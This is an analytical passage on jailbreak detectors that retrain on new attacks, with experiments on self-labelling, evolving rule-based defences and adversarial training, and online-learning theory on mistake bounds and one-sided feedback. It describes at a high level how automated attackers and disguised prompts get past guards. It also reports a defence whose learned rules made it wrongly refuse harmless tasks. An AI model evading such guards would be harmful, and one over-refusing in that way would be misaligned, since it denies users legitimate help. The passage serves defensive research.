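The researchers used 188 archived copies of the site to estimate the daily vote count v_i of each of 76 exploits, the reusable parts of the jailbreaks. An exploit enters the stream on the day it received the most net votes. For each day, the researchers drew ten jailbreaks, each equally likely to come from a novice or an experienced user. A novice picks exploit i with a probability proportional to v_i, because popular exploits are easy to find. An experienced user follows trends and picks with a probability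 proportional to dv_i/dt, the rate at which its votes are changing, with negative values counted as zero.

Suppose an old exploit has 300 votes and gains one a day, while a new one has 100 votes and gains nine a day. The novice picks the new one 25% of the time and the experienced user picks it 90% of the time, so the new exploit makes up 57.5% of that day's attacks on average.

This gave 3,000 attacks. The researchers added about 900 dated jailbreaks, mostly from online forums, and 19,650 benign WildChat prompts. Where an exploit lacked a harmful request, they added a different request each time, so that a detector couldn't succeed by memorising requests. The exploits are real, but how often most of them appear is based on the model of novices and experienced users.

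The 3,000 attacks use each of the 76 exploits about 40 times on average. Most of the stream therefore consists of familiar exploits with new requests, the kind of attack that guards in the earlier experiments learned most easily. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers don't know about the detector and don't try to get around it.

Even on this fairly easy stream, the share of jailbreaks that the detector missed without updates rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Its scores for the hardest jailbreaks declined gradually, which suggested a way to update it without paying people to label new prompts.

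### Retraining on the detector's own labels

In self-labelling, the current detector labels each week's new prompts as attacks or benign. The developer adds them to all the earlier data and retrains the detector, treating the labels as correct. Piet and colleagues retrained their detector weekly in this way, using human labels for the first month only. Retraining cut the share of attacks it missed from about 4% to 0.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and using correct labels throughout did no better.

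They repeated this comparison ten times with different random seeds. The miss rate of the detector without updates was uncertain by two percentage points either way, so the improvement could be anywhere from about sevenfold to twentyfold. They ran the other experiments only once, so small differences in those results are unreliable.

A detector can improve by training on its own labels if the attacks change little between updates. Suppose attacks are points on a line, and the detector recognises any attack within a distance of 1 from one it has trained on. If the attacks move 0.3 a week and the developer retrains weekly, the detector labels each week's attacks correctly and then trains on them, so its range moves with the attacks. If the developer retrains every four weeks, the attacks move 1.2 between updates and the detector misses the newest ones.

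The detector cannot catch a new kind of attack at a distance of 5, however often the developer retrains it. It also labels this attack benign, so the next round of training teaches it to let the attack through.

The measurements are consistent with this when the detector starts with only one week of human labels. The table gives the share of jailbreaks missed at a false positive rate of 0.3%.

| Retraining | Correct labels | Detector's own labels |
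|---|---|---|
| Never | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Every two months | 0.4% | 4.5% |
| Monthly | 0.2% | 4.4% |
| Weekly | 0.2% | 2.7% |

Retraining the detector on correct labels removed most of the misses, even when done only every two months. Retraining it on its own labels had almost no benefit unless done weekly. At a looser false positive rate of 1%, the detector missed 2.5% of jailbreaks when retrained weekly on its own labels, slightly more than the 2.0% it missed when never retrained.

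Starting with more human labels greatly reduced the share of attacks missed. After a full month of human labels, weekly self-labelling missed only 0.2% of attacks at a false positive rate of 0.3%. Retraining frequency also mattered less, with monthly and weekly self-labelling both missing 0.3% of attacks in the last month of data at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The month of labels probably covered enough of the early exploits for the detector to label the later ones correctly.

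Piet and colleagues also tried to save computation by retraining only on the prompts the detector was least sure about, which ought to be the most informative. At a false positive rate of 1%, keeping half the data raised the miss rate from 0.2% to 2.2%, and keeping a tenth raised it to 3.2%. Both are worse than the 2.0% miss rate of a detector with no updates.

This is probably because the detector's own labels are wrong most often on these prompts, so dropping the easy prompts leaves a training set with a higher share of errors. Sangfor also favours hard samples, but it checks their labels before training, so the two results don't conflict.

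How well self-labelling works also depends on the detector's starting accuracy. TinyLlama, a smaller model, initially missed 6.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate. Weekly retraining reduced this to 0.3% with correct labels, but only to 5.4% with the model's own labels. The model had enough capacity to learn the new attacks, but its labels contained too many errors for effective retraining.

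The researchers tested the self-trained detector on two automated attacks that don't appear in the stream. It had caught 99.7% of the jailbreaks in the stream, but among the automated attacks that got harmful answers, it caught only 10% of one kind and 14% of the other. Ten months of updates had kept it current with human-written jailbreaks in a single message, but had done little to prepare it for other kinds of attack.

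The researchers propose a slower monitor for such cases. When a model gives a harmful answer, the monitor separates the exploit from the request and tries the exploit with ten other harmful requests. If the answers cover at least five categories of harm, it flags a jailbreak. This monitor caught 51% of one new kind of attack and 79% of the other. It doesn't rely on a prompt's resemblance to earlier attacks, so it can supply labels for prompts that the detector would misclassify.

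Retraining on user traffic brings another risk, because attackers may contaminate the examples used for retraining, as Huang and colleagues warn.

### Attackers who respond to each update

A real attacker who fails can try something else. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) tested its defence against two automated attackers, AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming, which revise their prompts after seeing the defended model's answers. Each attacker had a fixed number of queries per harmful request.

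Self-Evolving Defense adds written rules to the protected model's instructions and isn't itself a classifier. After each conversation, a judge decides whether the model did something harmful. If so, the system writes a rule describing what to look for and how to respond. It retrieves the most relevant rules before later conversations. As in predict-then-update, the system handles each conversation before learning from it, but it updates only after a successful attack.

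The table compares attack success rates for this defence, for no defence and for Llama Guard 3, which stays fixed.

| Protected model | Attacker | No defence | Llama Guard 3 | Self-Evolving Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 97.9% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | X-Teaming | 50.0% | 39.9% | 7.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3% | 29.3% | 7.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | X-Teaming | 15.6% | 14.9% | 8.5% |
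| Kimi K3 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4% | 16.6% | 10.4% |
| Kimi K3 | X-Teaming | 28.1% | 15.6% | 10.5% |

Llama Guard's results look very poor partly because a request counts as a successful attack if any attempt gets through. The new defence is scored by the same rule and still does better than Llama Guard in every row. Its advantage over no defence ranges from less than twofold to more than sixfold, and is smallest on models that already resist the attacks fairly well.

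Le and colleagues also tracked AutoDAN-Turbo across 100 harmful requests against DeepSeek V4 Flash. Without a defence, 98 succeeded, after a median of 3 rounds of revision. With the evolving rules, 10 succeeded, after a median of 11.5 rounds. Those 10 include successes from when the defence had yet to learn from earlier attacks. Most of the early requests succeeded while its memory was empty, and only a few isolated ones did later.

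To measure the effect of later updates, the researchers froze the rules after 100 requests in another run and let X-Teaming continue. Over the whole run, the attack success rate was 23.4% with no defence, 13.4% with frozen rules and 9.4% with rules that kept evolving. These rates would match 75, 43 and 30 successes in 320 requests, the number used in some of their other tests. If so, the updates after the first 100 requests prevented 13 successes. The updates during the first 100 requests provided most of the benefit, even though the attacker kept adapting.

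The defense's performance also depends on how it stores past attacks. On DeepSeek V4 Flash, retrieving past successful attacks as reminders cut AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate from 98% to 42%. Turning the attacks into general rules lowered it to 28%, and merging related rules under broader ones lowered it to 18%. Fine-tuning probably beat regex on RapidResponseBench's variants because it, too, generalized better from the attacks it had seen.

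The rules made the system slightly worse at harmless tasks. In a test of multi-step tasks, 14 rules learned from 11 harmful conversations raised wrongful refusals from 0% to 5.1%. Performance fell a little further when the defence kept learning during the harmless tasks, because the judge misclassified some of them as attacks and wrote rules that then blocked similar tasks. Self-labelling can therefore teach a system to refuse harmless work, as happened here, as well as to accept attacks, as can happen with Piet and colleagues' detector.

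### Rules learned from the first batch

Hu and Hooi (2026) report even faster learning in *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*. Their defence also writes a rule after each successful attack. The rule describes the attack's format but not the harmful topic, so that one rule can cover a whole family. Hu and Hooi started with an empty memory and ran one attack family at a time against a Gemini 3 model, in batches of 20. After the first batch, the attack success rate fell to nearly zero for all four families.

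The attackers in this experiment didn't adapt to the defence. Each attack family used the same method on new requests throughout, so the attacks were in-distribution. Their near-zero success after 20 attacks agrees with the earlier measurements. Hu and Hooi report that the defence also held up against an attack designed to avoid triggering its rules.

The totals for the full streams are harder to accept. For one family, the attack success rate was 25.7% without a defence and 0.1% with one, including the period before the defence had learned anything. If the first 20 attacks had succeeded at the undefended rate, about five would have got through. Five successes are about 1% of a stream of 520 requests, the size of the researchers' request set. A rule learned from the first success could have protected against the rest of the batch, but even one success in 520 is 0.2%. The 0.1% might be an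 average over several runs, or the judge that scored the results might have classified some responses differently from the judge that triggered the learning.

In Hu and Hooi's test on harmless prompts with alarming wording, wrongful refusals rose from 3.6% with an empty memory to 9.6% with rules for all four families, although their abstract says that wrongful refusals don't increase as the memory grows. They attribute the rise to the component that matches prompts to attack types, which mistakes phrases such as "kill a process" for attacks. But these mistakes are harmless when the memory is empty, because there is no rule to apply. Each new rule creates another way for a mistaken match to cause a refusal, so the growth of the memory is part of the cause.

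### Rounds of adversarial training

The two rule-based defences learned within tens or hundreds of attacks, but neither experiment measured what happens when both sides devote far more resources. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues studied this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) using adversarial training, in which the defender repeatedly attacks its own model and trains on the results. They used classifiers with between 7.6 million and about 14 billion parameters. Most tasks were ordinary, such as recognising spam, and an attack succeeded if it made the classifier change a correct answer to a wrong one.

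On the spam task, they plotted attack success after successive rounds of 1,000 training examples each. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation in total, because they use more on each example. If this result also holds for jailbreaks, a developer who has seen only a few real ones and has plenty of computing power would do better with a larger guard. Piet and colleagues also found that the larger model was more accurate before any updates, when TinyLlama missed about three times as many jailbreaks.

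Howe and colleagues then measured how much computation an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate against a classifier, depending on how much computation the defender used for adversarial training. On a log-log plot of attacker computation against defender computation, the slope was below 1 for every model size, so doubling the defender's computation less than doubled the attacker's.

For example, with a slope of 0.5, the compute needed for an attack would grow as the square root of the defender's training compute. If the defender trained with a hundred times as much compute, an attack would need only ten times as much. The training would still help, but an attacker whose compute grew as fast as the defender's would succeed more and more often.

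The attacker's advantage shrank as the models got larger, and Howe and colleagues suggest that it could eventually reverse. The comparison also understates the defender's position because it leaves out that the attacker must spend compute on each new prompt, whereas one round of training protects against every later attack. This matters little to an attacker who needs a single harmful answer, but a tenfold rise in the compute needed for each answer could be prohibitive for someone who needs thousands.

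## What online-learning theory guarantees about the number of mistakes

The automated attackers in the last section chose each new prompt after seeing how the defence had handled earlier ones. Online-learning theorists assume an opponent at least as strong, and they can still prove a limit on the total number of mistakes some learners make.

They treat learning as a game played in rounds. In each round:

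1. an example arrives, such as a prompt;
2. the learner predicts its label, attack or benign;
3. the learner finds out the true label and may update.

Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, measured a learner by the largest number of mistakes it can make on any sequence of examples. An adversary may choose the examples and their order, as long as one fixed rule from a known set of candidates labels them all correctly. For a jailbreak classifier, a missed attack and a wrongly blocked harmless prompt each count as one mistake, so a bound on mistakes limits their sum.

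### Halving the list of candidate rules

Suppose prompts can use ten techniques, such as letter shifts, Base64 and role-play. Some of the ten appear only in attacks, and every attack uses at least one of those. The right rule is then to block any prompt that uses an attack-only technique, and the learner has to work out which techniques those are. Each technique is either attack-only or not, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 candidate rules.

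The halving algorithm keeps every rule that has been right so far and predicts whatever the majority of them predict. When the prediction is wrong, at least half of the remaining rules were wrong too, and the algorithm drops them. After M mistakes, at most N/2^M of the original N rules remain. The correct rule always survives, so N/2^M is at least 1, and therefore

M ≤ log₂ N.

With 1,024 rules, the algorithm makes at most 10 mistakes, however many prompts arrive.

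For example, suppose the first prompt asks for train times using two techniques, a grandmother character and a letter-shift cipher. Of the 1,024 possible blacklists, 768 contain at least one of these techniques, so the algorithm blocks the prompt. If the prompt is harmless, blocking it was a mistake, and the algorithm keeps only the 256 lists that contain neither technique.

A guard that memorises treats each combination of techniques as a separate attack family and blocks a family only after missing one attack from it. With K families, it makes at most K mistakes. Ten techniques form 1,023 combinations, so if all ten are on the blacklist, this guard can make 1,023 mistakes, while the halving algorithm makes at most 10.

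The whole difference comes from assuming that one short blacklist covers all the combinations, which is close to the idea in *Adversarial Déjà Vu* that new jailbreaks mostly recombine old techniques. If the K families are unrelated, each could be harmful or harmless regardless of the rest, so there are 2^K candidate rules and the halving bound is K, which is no better than memorising. No deterministic learner can guarantee fewer mistakes, because an adversary can present one example from each family and declare every prediction wrong. AdaptiveGuard took a median of two updates per attack type, close to the memoriser's one.

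### More realistic sets of rules

The halving bound is useless for a real guard if we count every rule the guard could represent. A guard with 8 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, has 2^(128 billion) possible settings, so the bound allows 128 billion mistakes. The halving algorithm would also have to keep a list of all those settings.

Littlestone's own algorithm, Winnow, avoids the list for one useful kind of rule. Suppose a program checks each prompt for n features, and a prompt is an attack if it has any of k particular ones. Winnow gives each feature a weight of 1 and predicts an attack when the weights of the features present add up to more than n/2. After a missed attack, it doubles the weights of the features that were present. After a false alarm, it sets them to zero. Littlestone proved that Winnow makes at most

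2k log₂ n + 2

mistakes. With 1,024 features of which three matter, that is 62. The halving algorithm would make at most 27, but it would have to track about 178 million rules instead of 1,024 weights.

*The Perceptron algorithm vs. Winnow* (Kivinen and Warmuth, 1995) shows that an adversary can force the perceptron, an older method that adds to weights instead of multiplying them, to make (n − k + 1)/2 mistakes on the same problem, or 511 in this example. A mistake bound depends on the learning algorithm as well as the set of rules, so Winnow's bound does not automatically apply to a guard that a developer fine-tunes.

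### The Littlestone dimension

A large set of rules can be much easier to learn than its size suggests. Suppose there are a million candidate rules, each of which blocks a different phrase and allows everything else. The halving bound is 19 mistakes, but a learner that allows every phrase until it misses the bad one makes at most one mistake, because that mistake identifies the correct rule.

Littlestone found the exact limit by drawing the adversary's options as a tree. Each branching point is an example, with one branch for the label "benign" and one for "attack". The adversary can use the tree if each path's labels, from top to bottom, agree with at least one candidate rule. For two unrelated families, the tree could start with a cipher prompt and have a role-play prompt on both branches. Its four paths match the four ways to label the two families.

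The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest tree of this kind in which every path is equally long. It is 2 for the two unrelated families, 10 for the blacklists and 1 for the million phrases. Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz (2009), in *Agnostic Online Learning*, gave the quantity this name and extended the theory to cases where no rule is perfect.

If the dimension is d, an adversary can make any deterministic learner err d times by walking down the tree and always taking the branch the learner didn't predict. Some rule agrees with every label on that path, so the adversary has kept to the restriction.

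A learner can also guarantee no more than d mistakes. For each new example, Littlestone's standard optimal algorithm splits the remaining rules into those that label it an attack and those that label it benign, then predicts the label given by the group with the larger dimension. The two groups can't both have dimension d, because joining their trees under the new example would make a tree of depth d + 1. If the prediction is wrong, the group that remains has dimension at most d − 1. The dimension can fall only d times, so d is the exact limit on mistakes.

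Randomising the predictions doesn't help much. Ben-David and colleagues point out that an adversary can still force an expected d/2 mistakes by choosing a path through the tree at random.

### Thresholds, and why a margin matters

For some very simple sets of rules, the number of mistakes has no limit. Suppose each prompt has a score between 0 and 1, and the right rule is to block every score at or above an unknown threshold. The adversary sends a prompt with a score of 0.5 and declares the classifier's prediction wrong. If the true label is therefore "attack", the threshold is at or below 0.5 and the adversary sends 0.25 next; if it is "benign", the threshold is above 0.5 and the adversary sends 0.75. Some threshold always fits the labels so far, so the adversary can keep forcing mistakes forever.

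The adversary can't force mistakes forever if the number of possible thresholds is limited. Littlestone showed that with 2^n thresholds it can force exactly n, so a guard that stores its threshold in 32 bits makes at most 32 mistakes. The adversary's method also depends on choosing difficult scores and the order in which they arrive. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues explain in *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) that thresholds are easy to learn when the scores arrive at random.

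A gap between the scores of attacks and benign prompts restores a limit on the number of mistakes, even with infinitely many possible thresholds. Suppose the learner already knows that a score of 0 is benign and a score of 1 is an attack, and no prompt ever scores within 0.05 of the true threshold. The learner gives each new prompt the label of the nearer known score. Each mistake then at least halves the distance between the highest known benign score and the lowest known attack score, which can't fall below 0.1. After three mistakes the distance is at most 0.125, so a fourth is impossible because it would bring the distance below 0.1.

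The perceptron extends the idea to prompts represented as lists of numbers, like the embeddings in RapidResponseBench. It keeps a weight vector w and predicts that a prompt x is an attack if w·x is positive. After each mistake, it replaces w with w + yx, where y is +1 for an attack and −1 for a benign prompt.

Suppose no vector x is longer than R, and some vector u of length 1 separates the two classes with a margin μ, which means that y(u·x) ≥ μ for every prompt. As *On the Perceptron's Compression* (2018) sets out, the mathematician Albert Novikoff's proof compares two rates of growth:

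- Each mistake increases w·u by at least μ. After M mistakes, starting from w = 0, w·u is at least Mμ.
- Each mistake increases the squared length of w by 2y(w·x) + |x|². The first part is never positive when the prediction was wrong, so the increase is at most R², and after M mistakes the length of w is at most R√M.

Since w·u can't exceed the length of w, Mμ ≤ R√M, and so

M ≤ (R/μ)².

With R = 1, the bound is 100 mistakes for a margin of 0.1 and 10,000 for a margin of 0.01. It doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, so longer embeddings don't by themselves make the guarantee worse. Ben-David and colleagues show that the corresponding Littlestone dimension is exactly 1/μ² for margin μ when R = 1, so no deterministic learner has a better guarantee in general.

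This guarantee is hard to apply to jailbreaks because the margin has to hold for every future prompt as well as for past ones. A developer can measure the margin only on the attacks and benign prompts collected so far. If an attacker later disguises an attack so that the embedding model places it among ordinary prompts, the margin becomes tiny or disappears, and the earlier estimate of the limit on mistakes no longer holds.

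### What a mistake bound implies about a learning curve

If a classifier is guaranteed to make at most M mistakes, its cumulative mistake count must eventually stop rising. Its average error rate over the first T prompts is at most M/T. With M = 10, that limit is 1% after 1,000 prompts and 0.1% after 10,000.

These limits don't imply that the error rate declines smoothly. Littlestone notes that an adversary can repeat one familiar example many times before sending examples that the learner can't yet handle. A guard with a limit of 10 mistakes could classify 9,000 prompts correctly and then get the next 10 wrong. A long flat stretch on the curve may therefore mean only that nobody has tried anything new.

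Slow updates can also multiply the number of mistakes. In the online-learning game, the learner updates before the next example arrives, but a real update can take a day. Littlestone's proof for the halving algorithm still works if the learner updates only after mistakes, which suits a developer who retrains only on failures. Suppose the limit without delay is M mistakes, and the old classifier can make up to D more while the developer prepares each update. The developer still needs at most M updates, but each can come with D + 1 mistakes, so the limit becomes M(D + 1). With M = 10 and D = 50, it rises from 10 to 510. Deploying updates faster lowers this limit even if the classifier learns no better.

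A published learning curve usually shows the error of each version of the classifier on separate test attacks. A mistake bound limits this error only if all training and test examples are independent random draws from the same source. The argument that derives this limit from the mistake bound is called online-to-batch conversion.

It uses the same sum as the previous section, with errors of both kinds in place of misses. If e_t is the guard's true error rate after t examples, the rates add up to the expected number of mistakes, which can't exceed M:

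e_0 + e_1 + … + e_(T−1) ≤ M (in expectation).

The average of these T error rates is therefore at most M/T. If a developer keeps all T versions and picks one at random, its expected error is also at most M/T. The argument doesn't guarantee that the latest version is as good as the average. Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile proved stronger limits in *On the Generalization Ability of On-line Learning Algorithms*. These limits hold with high probability and depend on how the learner did on the actual data.

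The in-distribution test in RapidResponseBench roughly meets the requirement of random draws, because the researchers made the training and test attacks the same way and divided the harmful requests at random. The variants don't meet it, and neither does a stream like the one in JailbreaksOverTime, where the popular jailbreaks change from month to month.

### When no rule is perfect

So far we have assumed that one of the candidate rules is perfect, which is unrealistic for simple rules about technique. Sangfor's test sets include both harmful and harmless role-play. No blacklist of techniques can classify both correctly, so the halving algorithm would eventually drop every rule on its list.

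Without a perfect rule, no finite limit on mistakes is possible. Theorists instead limit regret, which is the number of mistakes the learner makes beyond those of the best single rule, chosen with hindsight. A common method is to lower the weight of a rule each time it errs instead of dropping it, and to predict at random in proportion to the weights. For N rules and T prompts, Ben-David and colleagues give a limit on expected regret of

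√(½ T ln N).

With the 1,024 blacklists and 10,000 prompts, this is about 186 extra mistakes, or 1.9% of the prompts. With a million prompts, it is about 1,860, or 0.19%. The total keeps growing but the average excess goes to zero. (For infinitely many rules with a Littlestone dimension of d, d ln T can replace ln N.)

If the best rule is nearly perfect, a better bound is available. When it makes at most M* mistakes, the learner's expected total is at most

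M* + √(2 M* ln N) + ln N.

If the best blacklist makes 50 mistakes in 10,000 prompts, the learner makes at most 83 on average, compared with 236 under the general bound.

These bounds compare the guard with the best rule in the set, which may be bad. If every blacklist misses a tenth of attacks, a guard with zero regret can also miss a tenth.

The regret bound also requires the true label to be independent of the learner's random choice. Suppose the only rules are "always block" and "always allow", and the adversary picks each label after seeing the prediction. The learner is then wrong in all T rounds, while the better of the two rules is wrong in at most half of them. If a guard always gives the same answer to the same prompt, an attacker who can test prompts on it knows its prediction before the real attack.

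Randomly wrong labels do much less damage. Suppose one rule is in fact perfect, but each label the learner sees has an independent chance of at most γ of being wrong. Ben-David and colleagues show that the expected number of mistakes, judged by the true labels, is at most

ln N / (1 − 2√(γ(1 − γ))).

For 1,024 rules, this gives 12 mistakes if up to 5% of labels are wrong and 52 if up to 25% are, regardless of T.

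This helps explain the problem with self-labelling described in the previous section. Learning suffers little if a person mislabels 5% of prompts at random, but a detector that labels its own training data makes the same error every time it processes an attack it doesn't recognise. For those attacks γ is close to 1, whereas the theorem requires it to be below one half for every kind of prompt. Both labellers could be 95% accurate overall, so overall accuracy doesn't show whether the theorem's condition is met.

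### Feedback only on prompts that get through

All these guarantees also assume that the learner receives the true label no matter what it predicts. If a guard lets a prompt through, a monitor can later check whether the model's answer was harmful. But a blocked prompt produces no answer to check, so the developer may never learn whether the user meant any harm.

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (2000), in *Apple tasting*, studied this kind of one-sided feedback. A learner decides whether to taste each apple or throw it away, and finds out whether an apple was rotten only by tasting it. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, give the example of a spam filter, since users often never check the messages it removes. For a guard, tasting means letting a prompt through, and a rotten apple is an attack:

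| Guard's decision | Prompt is harmless | Prompt is an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Let through | Correct, and the developer can find out | Mistake, and the developer can find out |
| Block | Mistake that stays hidden | Correct, but without confirmation |

In papers on apple tasting, "accept" is the positive prediction, so a false positive is an attack that the guard lets through and a false negative is a harmless prompt that it blocks. The terms have the opposite meanings for guards.

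One-sided feedback reveals the attacks a guard missed but not the harmless prompts it blocked. This doesn't affect the mistake limit of the memoriser described earlier, which blocks only prompts already known to be harmful. Its only mistakes are missed attacks, so it still makes at most K mistakes. A guard that generalises from a few attacks may also block harmless prompts, so it needs a way to detect those mistakes.

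Helmbold and colleagues' solution is to taste some apples that look rotten. Suppose that with full feedback a learner would let through at most A attacks and wrongly block at most B harmless prompts. With one-sided feedback, it lets through each prompt it would otherwise block with a small probability p. Over T prompts, this lets through at most pT extra attacks on average. For each of the B wrong blocks it has to learn from, it makes about 1/p of them before it happens to let one through and sees the label. The total is at most

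A + pT + B/p,

which is smallest when p = √(B/T). This gives their limit of A + 2√(TB). With A = 10, B = 1 and T = 10,000, the learner lets through 1% of suspicious prompts and makes up to 210 mistakes, instead of 11 with full feedback.

Raman and colleagues showed how much the direction of the feedback affects the number of mistakes. If one unknown kind of prompt is an attack and every other kind is harmless, a guard can let everything through and make a single mistake. If one unknown kind is harmless and every other kind is an attack, the guard mostly blocks, and it can find the exception only by risking letting attacks through. With infinitely many kinds, the number of mistakes in this second case grows with √T. With 1,024 kinds, the guard can let each one through once and make at most 1,023 mistakes in total.

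With full feedback and a perfect rule, the worst-case number of mistakes either has a fixed limit or grows in proportion to T, never to √T. One-sided feedback makes less difference when no rule is perfect. For N rules, Raman and colleagues prove that the regret is at most 3√(T ln N), or about 790 extra mistakes for the 1,024 blacklists and 10,000 prompts, roughly four times the limit with full feedback.

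Deliberately answering one in a hundred suspicious prompts would be reckless if some of them ask about biological weapons. Chase and Mehalel (2024) proved in *Deterministic Apple Tasting* that if some rule in a set is always correct, and a randomised learner can learn the set from one-sided feedback, then a deterministic learner can too. But their deterministic learner also gets feedback only on the examples it accepts.

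Unlike the learner in the apple-tasting model, a developer can check blocked prompts for mistakes. Staff can review a sample of them, or the model can answer them and send the answers only to a monitor. Sangfor's test sets contain harmless prompts that its live guard had blocked, so the company evidently finds at least some of these errors.

A developer who reviews stored prompts can also choose their order. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) studies learners that have this choice, which can greatly reduce the number of mistakes. In the threshold problem, a reviewer can start with the lowest score and assume that each prompt is harmless until the first attack turns up. Every prompt with a higher score must also be an attack, so the reviewer makes only one mistake, whereas an adversary who controlled the order could force an unlimited number. Choosing the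 order helps much less when a single harmless kind of prompt is hidden among infinitely many harmful kinds, because the number of mistakes still grows roughly with the square root of the number of prompts.

In another respect, real feedback is worse than in apple tasting, where the learner always recognises a rotten apple after tasting it. GuardrailAgent's check on the model's answers missed most of the successful attacks that had got past its input check. The system treats its decisions to let those attacks through as correct, so it leaves them out of its own count of mistakes.

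## What theory predicts when attacks arrive at random

A mistake bound holds even when an adversary picks every prompt. Most published curves come from an easier setting, where the experimenter draws the training and test attacks at random from the same pool. Theorists model this by fixing a distribution of prompts and training a learner on n independent draws from it. The learner's expected error is its error averaged over all possible sets of draws.

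The threshold problem from the previous section is much easier when prompts arrive at random. If their scores are random and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the gap between the highest known benign score and the lowest known attack score shrinks as more prompts arrive. After n prompts the gap averages about 2/n, and a guard that puts its threshold in the middle misclassifies about 1/(2n) of new prompts. That is 0.5% after 100 prompts and 0.05% after 1,000.

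### Three possible rates

Bousquet and colleagues proved that for any set of at least three candidate rules, the best learner's error falls at one of only three rates, provided that some rule in the set is perfect or as close to perfect as we like:

- exponentially, like e^(−n), so that a fixed number of extra examples always cuts the error by about the same factor;
- like 1/n, so that twice the data halves the error;
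- arbitrarily slowly, which means that the error still goes to zero but nobody can promise a rate in advance.

The trees used to define the Littlestone dimension determine which of the first two rates applies. The rate is exponential unless the adversary has a single tree that continues forever along every branch.

Suppose the right rule blocks any prompt containing at least t fake examples of a model complying, as in a many-shot attack, and t could be any whole number. If the adversary starts with a prompt that contains 100 examples and its label is "attack", then t is at most 100 and the adversary can force only a few more mistakes. Starting with a million examples would let it force more, so no fixed mistake bound exists. But every tree still has a branch that ends, so the rate is exponential. If the threshold could instead be any real number between 0 and 1, the adversary could always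 split the remaining interval again, so the tree would never end and the rate would be 1/n.

A second kind of tree separates 1/n from arbitrarily slow rates. In a VC-Littlestone (VCL) tree, the adversary presents one example at the first step, two at the second, three at the third and so on, and each combination of labels has to fit at least one rule. If the tree can continue forever, as it can with infinitely many unrelated attack families, no rate is guaranteed.

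When there is no infinite Littlestone tree, some online learner eventually stops making mistakes on any sequence that the rules allow, though nobody can say in advance when. Bousquet and colleagues divide the training data into batches, run the online learner on each one, and take a majority vote of the resulting classifiers. Once the batches are long enough, most of the classifiers are usually right. More data then adds more classifiers to the vote, and the chance that the majority is wrong falls exponentially.

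### Universal and worst-case guarantees

Theorists call these rates universal because they hold for every distribution of prompts. The guarantee is weaker than it sounds. For a rate R, it says that

expected error after n examples ≤ C × R(cn),

where the constants C and c may be different for each distribution. The older worst-case guarantee has to use the same constants for all of them. At best, that guarantee falls like d/n, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way.

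Suppose one attack family makes up a share p of all prompts, and the guard misses the family until it has trained on one example of it. After training on the first n prompts, the guard makes a mistake on the next one only if that prompt belongs to the family and none of the first n did, which has probability p(1 − p)^n.

| Family's share of prompts | Error after 9 prompts | After 99 | After 999 |
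|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.9% | 0.0003% | practically 0 |
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.37% | 0.00004% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.09% | 0.037% |
| Worst share for that column | 3.9% | 0.37% | 0.037% |

Every row with a fixed share eventually falls exponentially. The last row falls only like 1/n because it uses the worst share for each sample size. A developer faces the same distribution at every sample size, so the universal rate describes the developer's curve better. But the developer can't use that rate to decide how many attacks to plan for, since the curve for a family with a 0.1% share has hardly begun to fall after 99 prompts.

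### Learners that merely fit the data

The learners that achieve the best universal rates are specially built. Many ordinary methods look for a rule that agrees with the training examples, an approach called empirical risk minimisation. Hanneke and Xu (2024), in *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization*, showed that the guaranteed error of such learners can fall at four rates: exponentially, like 1/n, like log(n)/n, or arbitrarily slowly. The exponential rate is guaranteed only if the learner chooses from a finite set of rules. If the set's VC dimension is infinite, the rate can be arbitrarily slow.

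The log(n)/n rate appears when each rule blocks exactly one phrase out of infinitely many. Suppose ordinary traffic consists of 1,000 equally common harmless phrases, and the right rule blocks a phrase that nobody uses. A cautious guard that blocks nothing until it has seen an attack makes no mistakes. A guard that merely fits its training data may block any phrase missing from that data, so until it has seen all 1,000 phrases, it can wrongly block 0.1% of prompts. Seeing them all takes about 7,500 prompts on average. At n = 7,500, log(n)/n is 0.12%, close to that 0.1% error, while 1/n is only 0.013%. The logarithm reflects the long wait for the last few phrases.

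These guarantees hold even if the classifier learns the worst rule that fits its training data. A fine-tuned guard is also trained to fit its data, but its pretraining on language makes it much more likely to learn some of those rules than others, so it could easily do better than the guarantees.

### Counting the families not yet seen

The rates describe the long run and leave out constants, so they don't give developers a curve to compare with data. Hutter (2021) derives such a curve in *Learning Curve Theory* for a much simpler learner, which memorises every type of example it has seen (for jailbreaks, every attack family) and fails on all others.

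Let p_k be the share of attacks that belong to family k. The chance that the first n attacks include none from family k is (1 − p_k)^n, and the chance that the next attack comes from family k is p_k. If one example is enough to learn a family, the expected miss rate is the sum over all families:

error(n) = p_1(1 − p_1)^n + p_2(1 − p_2)^n + p_3(1 − p_3)^n + …

The formula gives the guard's miss rate, not the attack success rate. It assumes that the mix of attacks stays the same, that retraining finishes before the next attack, and that learning one family does not affect detection of the others.

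With ten equally common families, every p_k is 0.1 and the sum is 0.9^n. The guard misses 35% of attacks after 10 observed attacks and 4% after 30. Each new attack removes a tenth of the remaining error, so the error halves about every 6.6 attacks. Summing the error over all attacks gives 10 expected misses, one per family, which is the memoriser's mistake bound from the previous section.

The exponential fall in missed attacks depends on the families being about equally common. In *The Missing Mass Problem*, Berend and Kontorovich (2011) worked out the worst mix for each number of observed attacks. For ten families and 100 observed attacks, the worst mix has nine families that each make up about 1% of attacks and one that makes up the rest. The guard would then still miss about 3.3% of attacks, compared with 0.003% if the ten families were equally common.

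### A few common families and a long tail

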